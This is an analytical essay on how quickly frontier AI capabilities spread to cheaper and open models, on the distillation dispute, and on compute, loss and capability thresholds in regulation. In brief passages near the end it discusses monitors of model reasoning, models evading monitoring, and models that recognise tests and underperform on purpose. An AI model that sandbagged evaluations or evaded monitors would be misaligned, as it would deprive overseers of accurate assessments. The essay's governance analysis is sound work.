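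The argument also assumes that everyone has the same methods. A developer with a tenth of the budget could get ahead if its methods were more than ten times as efficient, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that this is unlikely to happen often. Testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and the richest companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, scaling laws for language models and the first reasoning models. Secrecy also helps the leaders. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's.

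If performance has a ceiling, the biggest spender still reaches it first but then loses its lead. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget adds almost nothing. Once others catch up, the former leader can't count on having a better model to defend against theirs.

A company can also create a dangerous capability without noticing it. Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available, when malicious users could be among the first to find them. In that case, the biggest spender would have had the capability first without getting any useful warning from it.

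### How far behind cheaper models are

In 2025, Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 12 months for models on one gaming graphics card, depending on the test. The average lag was 6.3 months on a general index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro and 7.4 on GPQA Diamond. It was 12.4 months in LMArena's user votes, even after an adjustment for style. The lag on LMArena may have been longer because developers can prepare a model for a known set of test questions more easily than for whatever users ask.

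Models run at home probably also lag further behind on long tasks. Epoch AI assumed that the card would keep 8,000 tokens of text in memory. That text takes up 6.6 of the card's roughly 30 gigabytes, which leaves room for a model with about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take up about 15 gigabytes and, by the same arithmetic, leave room for only about 25 billion parameters.

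Open-weight models too large for a home computer stay closer to the frontier. From January to May 2026, the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's capability index. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

These figures depend on what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. That was above GPT-5 (150.0), released more than eight months earlier in August 2025, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier in November. Epoch AI measures the lag from the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than the open one. It counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the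 higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The average gap in scores was 8 points. The frontier has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so the gap equals a little over six months of progress, in line with the stricter test.

Benchmark tuning can make the lag look shorter than it is. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for public ones. If training on similar exercises raises a model's score by 5 points on an index that rises 15 points a year, it hides four months of lag. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies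 to keep private questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores.

A good score on public tests is therefore weak evidence about a dangerous skill those tests don't cover, such as writing exploits, which Kimi K3 did poorly. AISI measured hacking directly and found a lag of 4 to 7 months.

All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released, so the true frontier may be further ahead. They measure how far behind open models are now, which does not establish how long open models will take to match today's best closed models.

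### What shortens the delay

The measured lags are much shorter than the simple model predicts. According to "Keeping up with the GPTs", Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. With costs falling fourfold a year, a tenfold difference in spending should produce a lag of about 20 months. If catch-up efficiency instead improved 16-fold to 60-fold a year, the lag would be about 7 to 10 months, closer to the measurements. Followers seem to benefit from more than the general fall in costs.

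Cheaper hardware explains little of this. The computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so hardware alone would take more than six years to make up a tenfold difference in spending.

Developers can catch up quickly by copying a leader's methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite having limited information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

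Copying has limits, though. A follower that learned the method on the day of a release might still need three months to train its own model. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need for research. The leaders can also copy good ideas from their followers, especially when those followers publish their models.

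If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can use its capabilities without further delay. A thief who stole the parameters could do the same. A developer that only sells access through an online service also spreads the capability, but it can monitor users and cut them off.

How long a capability stays expensive can depend on whether a few companies publish their models, which is hard to predict. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed one.

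A follower can also train on a leader's outputs. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that such distillation makes training several times as efficient across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times. If it reduced the compute needed threefold, the 20-month lag in the earlier example would fall to about 10 months. Distillation takes relatively little data, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Distillation can save much more compute when a developer wants only one narrow ability, which is worrying because someone planning an attack may not need a model good at everything.

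### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it made developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper. They considered DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring data this way.

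Some of the dates in the agencies' account don't fit. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But those models came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's release in January, so they could have helped only with later DeepSeek models. This is a reason for caution about the agencies' account of which model contributed to which, though it doesn't refute the wider accusation.

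China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry instead defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

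Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models. In July, American officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. The regulators said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages for training a Qwen model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation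 could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to use American models for it.

The documents show that distillation is common, but they don't show how much of China's progress it explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

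Some AI researchers think the importance of distillation has been exaggerated. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, explains that developers mainly use a stronger model's answers to give their own model a start in reasoning or in a new field. They still have to generate and filter more examples, then do extensive reinforcement learning. He argues that distillation accounts for less of the final result as developers scale up reinforcement learning. He also points out that the strongest model is not always the best teacher.

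The American agencies wrote that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the timing makes it likely that Fable 5 had no effect on K3 as a teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly accepts that distillation helps but argues that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much.

The claim that distillation is the main reason for China's progress looks too strong, because Kimi K3.1 Pro gained so much from further reinforcement learning on an existing base model. Moonshot may have used other models' answers at that stage too, though. Distillation could still make a capability affordable much sooner. If costs fall fourfold a year, even a threefold saving brings a capability forward by more than nine months.

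### The first holder or the thousandth

Pilz and colleagues expect the most severe risks to come from the most capable models, at least for a time. When the first holder gets a new capability, nobody has yet built defences against it. Kembery is more concerned about how many actors have the capability, and notes that nuclear weapons would have been far harder to control if they had been easier to make. As costs fall, more people will be able to use a dangerous capability, including some whom no government is watching.

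A simple calculation shows how much numbers matter. If each of n independent holders has a probability m of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Suppose the first company to hold a dangerous capability is careless and has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. Later there are a thousand holders, each a tenth as likely to cause one. The yearly chance of at least one disaster is then 63%. To bring that back to 1%, defences would have to stop about 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

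The thousandth holder of a dangerous capability poses a greater threat than the first if defences have barely improved in the meantime, but a smaller one if they have improved enormously. A model that nobody can control could be too dangerous for anyone to have. Even if the first company to build such a model recognised the problem and shut it down, falling costs would eventually let a less careful developer build another.

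In cybersecurity, defenders can use the leading models to find and repair flaws during the delay, before attackers have anything comparable. If, for illustration, they repaired a fifth of the remaining flaws every month, 41% would be left after 4 months and 11% after 10 months. The outcome could therefore depend heavily on whether the true lag is closer to the estimate from public benchmarks or the one from private benchmarks. Old systems that nobody updates would stay vulnerable however long the delay lasted.

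Defenders may also be unable to use the whole delay. If a capability stays exclusive for six months, but its developer takes two months to notice it and another month to warn the right people, defenders have only three months to make repairs. A developer that tests its models before release and shares what it finds can give defenders more time than the published lags suggest, because those lags are measured from a model's release.

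Even after the delay ends, the leaders may still have better models and enough computing power to run far more copies of them. In cybersecurity, this could help defenders detect attacks quickly and find flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. But the law may limit such defences, since an automated defence might need access to sensitive networks, and protecting people from manipulation could mean reading their private messages.

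A better model helps defenders less where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues worry that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Defences in biology may need to rely more on physical obstacles, such as controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders, which could still work once the knowledge is easy to obtain. A few months' warning is unlikely to be enough to put such measures in place worldwide, so governments would have to start before the capability appeared.

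## Limits on training compute and their alternatives

A government that wants to act before a dangerous capability appears has to decide which models to watch. If such capabilities first arise in very large training runs, it can concentrate on the few companies that can afford them. If they arise from better methods, a rule about the size of training runs will miss some of the dangerous models. And if the greatest danger comes from cheap copies, rules for the original developer can only delay it. Laws in Europe and the United States rely on training compute, but some researchers would instead limit pretraining loss, tested capability or the search for more efficient methods.

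### The thresholds in force

A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a model's developer takes on extra legal duties. No current threshold forbids a larger training run.

The EU's AI Act formally regulates capability. Under *Article 51* (European Commission text), a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and regulators presume that it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as equally capable, and it can revise the threshold as algorithms or hardware improve.

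California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher. The definition in *California SB 53* (2025), from the AI legislation archive AGORA, is almost word for word the same as the one in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

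| Law | Threshold | What the developer counts | Main duties above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | All training, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Publish a transparency report; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force |
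| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Publish a transparency report; report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

In both American states, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The description of the EU's count comes from PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

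The American definitions leave an obvious gap for distillation, because a new small model trained on a large one's answers is not a modified version of the large one. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, but the amended law has no such clause. Even the original clause would have missed cheaper distillation. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took less than $30,000 to train, if it cost as much per operation as the company says V3 did. The EU's guidelines are stricter, since a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from did.

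People who adapt someone else's model mostly escape the EU's rules. They take on a provider's duties only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than was used to pretrain Kimi K2. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute. Someone who removed the safeguards from an open-weight model would therefore almost never reach the limit.

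President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of even the lower threshold. A threshold low enough to catch specialised tools of that kind would also cover a lot of ordinary academic work.

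### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as an initial filter. They would use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, then test those models to help decide what safeguards they need. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) adopts the same argument, on the grounds that training compute correlates with capability and risk and is easier to quantify than other inputs.

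A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, and an outsider can check it from the hardware. Ten thousand chips that each achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly ten months to reach 10²⁶. Officials who review the definitions in California's law each year are to consider both early certainty for developers and verification by outsiders. It is hard to think of another measure that does as well on both.

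Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Inference compute and distillation weaken that relationship.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) thinks inference compute could make training-compute thresholds ineffective, since a model below the threshold might match one above it if its user spends enough on inference. He thinks this effect is limited because an old model soon stops benefiting from more inference compute. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount might be unable to use most of it. A threshold that included inference compute would depend on how people use a model as well as on how its developer trained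 it, and would be much harder to enforce.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated in two opposite ways. As budgets grow, more models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so models that have it can fall below the threshold. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 10²⁵ in two years. A regulator who wants to watch only the leading developers should therefore keep raising the threshold, while one who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous skill should keep lowering it.

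Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute as an alternative measure, which would in principle correct for better methods. To use it, a regulator would need to know how fast methods improve, and published estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP two years from now could count as anything from 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.6 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP.

### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

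Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they are not "frontier models" under California's definition. SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for them, though the company can still publish the same information. Europe's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may still cover them.

This is a serious problem for the 10²⁶ figure and a smaller one for Heim and Koessler's argument. Wrongly selecting a harmless model leads to some unnecessary testing, but if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody is obliged to examine it. Officials can lower the number, though, and the Commission can do so without a new law. California's legislators anticipated the difficulty and wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

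The disclosure supports Hooker's claim that a hard-coded compute threshold soon goes out of date, but it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Mythos Preview may well have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If it was, the American thresholds would still have covered the first model with its ability to attack networks, but missed some later models that had the same ability and were trained with less compute.

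### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a measure that companies could share. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would agree not to train below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

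Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit applies equally to a developer that trains a bigger base model and one that finds a better way to pretrain it. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers it to compute alone for that reason, but isn't sure it is the right measure. A loss limit doesn't account for capabilities gained after pretraining, such as the reasoning that DeepSeek's small models learned through distillation.

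Kaplan's reply sets out three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises:

- Loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.
- A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, which would make evasion almost free.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

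The loss figures strongly support the first objection. The third is more speculative because it depends on how companies would respond, but if Kaplan is right, the limit could make models less safe.

A developer could evade a limit based on loss by altering a model so that it always gives 5% of its probability to a meaningless token. The software would then ignore that token, so users would notice nothing. The change would multiply every correct token's probability by 0.95, which would raise the loss by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. That is more than the difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

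The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a more extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet it could be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues expect competent auditors to catch such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model further to reveal hidden abilities. They are less sure about changes made for legitimate reasons that also affect perplexity, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

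Larsen and colleagues worry more about what would happen when the limit ended. Companies could keep inventing better methods without using them in large pretraining runs. If methods improved threefold a year during a two-year limit, a company that then resumed large runs, or a thief who had stolen the methods, could increase effective compute ninefold at once. They call this an overhang. The delay would still have some value, because safety researchers would have had two more years, and companies might lift the limit gradually or never.

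They also suspect that existing base models may already be good enough for further training to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then find ways round the limit. They still favour the proposal as a first step, provided that an independent body judges compliance, but they would prefer a version that also restricts progress in pretraining methods.

### Comparing one laboratory with another

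A limit on loss that applies to several companies needs a unit that is comparable across their models. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their average loss per token. Suppose company A's model divides a test text into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 800, and company B's model divides the same text into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.65, for a total of 845. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop B but not A, even though B's model predicts the text less well.

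*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by converting every model's result to one common token count:

adjusted loss = (n_B × L_B) / n_A

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of tokens the two models split the same text into, and L_B is B's average loss per token. B's adjusted loss is 1,300 × 0.65 / 1,000 = 0.845, which is worse than A's 0.80, as it should be. In reply to criticism like Davidmanheim's, OpenAI staff said that such adjustments are easy and that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule.

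The companies would also need to use the same test text, since each now uses its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare one fairly easily. If a shared test were used to enforce a limit, developers would, unusually, gain by doing badly on it. Keeping the questions secret, the usual precaution against cheating, stops developers from training on them to raise their scores but wouldn't stop them from scoring low on purpose.

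### Limits on measured capability

A limit on capability applies directly to what people worry about, such as a model's ability to break into networks. It applies whether the model gained that ability through size, reinforcement learning or distillation. A rule based on AISI's tests on networks with basic defences would have treated Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 alike.

Several companies already set capability thresholds voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers name in advance the capabilities that would create an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. California's SB 53 makes part of this practice law by requiring large developers to publish how they define and assess these thresholds. In this respect, California uses compute to decide which models need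 assessment and capability to decide what happens next, much as Heim and Koessler recommend.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Research speed matters because Kaplan mainly wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight.

The weakness of this approach is that dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. A dangerous model might pass as safe because the testers allowed it too few tokens or attempts. Hacking tests are quick to repeat, but a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues takes so long that a developer may have a newer model before it ends.

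Testers also run out of sufficiently hard tasks as models improve, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Pachocki expects that future models will be better at recognising tests and that current auditing methods will work less well. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, or its developer could train it to. Auditors would again have to try to bring out hidden skills with further training.

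A capability limit also takes effect late, because nobody can fully test a model before it exists. By the time a test reveals a dangerous skill, the parameters are on a company's computers, where someone could steal them. Loss and compute are therefore still useful. Kaplan calls loss an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a developer could use it to decide when to pause and test. Regulators could use compute to filter which models to test, since without some filter they would have to test every modified version of every open-weight model.

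### Restricting research on efficient methods

Better methods gradually weaken any limit on training compute. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after about four years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and after about 20 months if it fell 16-fold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, therefore proposed a treaty in 2025 that would cap training compute and also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would verify the caps by tracking AI chips.

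Such a ban would cover the route that compute caps miss and prevent the overhang that Larsen and colleagues describe. It would not stop a company from using known methods on more hardware, so it makes sense only alongside a cap.

Small experiments would be very hard to police. The largest models in Patel and Han's study of training methods took 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one chip at the speed assumed above could do in about seven hours. Inspectors could not find every experiment of that size, and thinking of an idea needs no hardware. A cap on training compute could still slow progress, because the most valuable past improvements took a lot of compute to develop and gave most of their benefit in large models. Keeping all training small would also reduce what those methods could achieve.

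Limiting the compute that companies spend on research may therefore be more practical. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define what such a limit should cover. The simplest definition is everything an AI company does, but they want to exempt safety research and serving outside customers. They accept that their definition will include some harmless work, because leaving out work that speeds up AI would be worse. They largely ignore activities that need little compute. A company could try to evade the limit by presenting research on better training as safety work or product development.

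To slow progress substantially, such a limit would probably have to be severe enough that companies gave up most of their experiments. If the equation Tadepalli used for Anthropic is roughly right, halving a company's research compute would slow progress by only 27%, and cutting it to a tenth would still leave progress at more than a third of its original rate.

Restrictions on research would have drawbacks even if they worked. A method that makes a dangerous model cheaper usually makes useful models cheaper too, and researchers may need the same knowledge to make AI safe. If companies responded by keeping their methods secret, outsiders would also find it harder to judge how close anyone was to developing a dangerous capability.

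Plan A, another proposal for slowing AI development, would instead make improvements in methods public. According to backslashN, the plan treats this as safe because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit the improvements. That reasoning fails if a cluster too small to attract attention can train a dangerous model, and backslashN fears, based on Anthropic's figures, that this is close to being possible. A commenter in the same discussion concludes that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If matching the first Fable 5 still takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, as he guesses, a covert project would need 10,000 chips for nearly ten months. Such a project would be difficult to hide today, but each further gain in efficiency would make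 hiding it easier.
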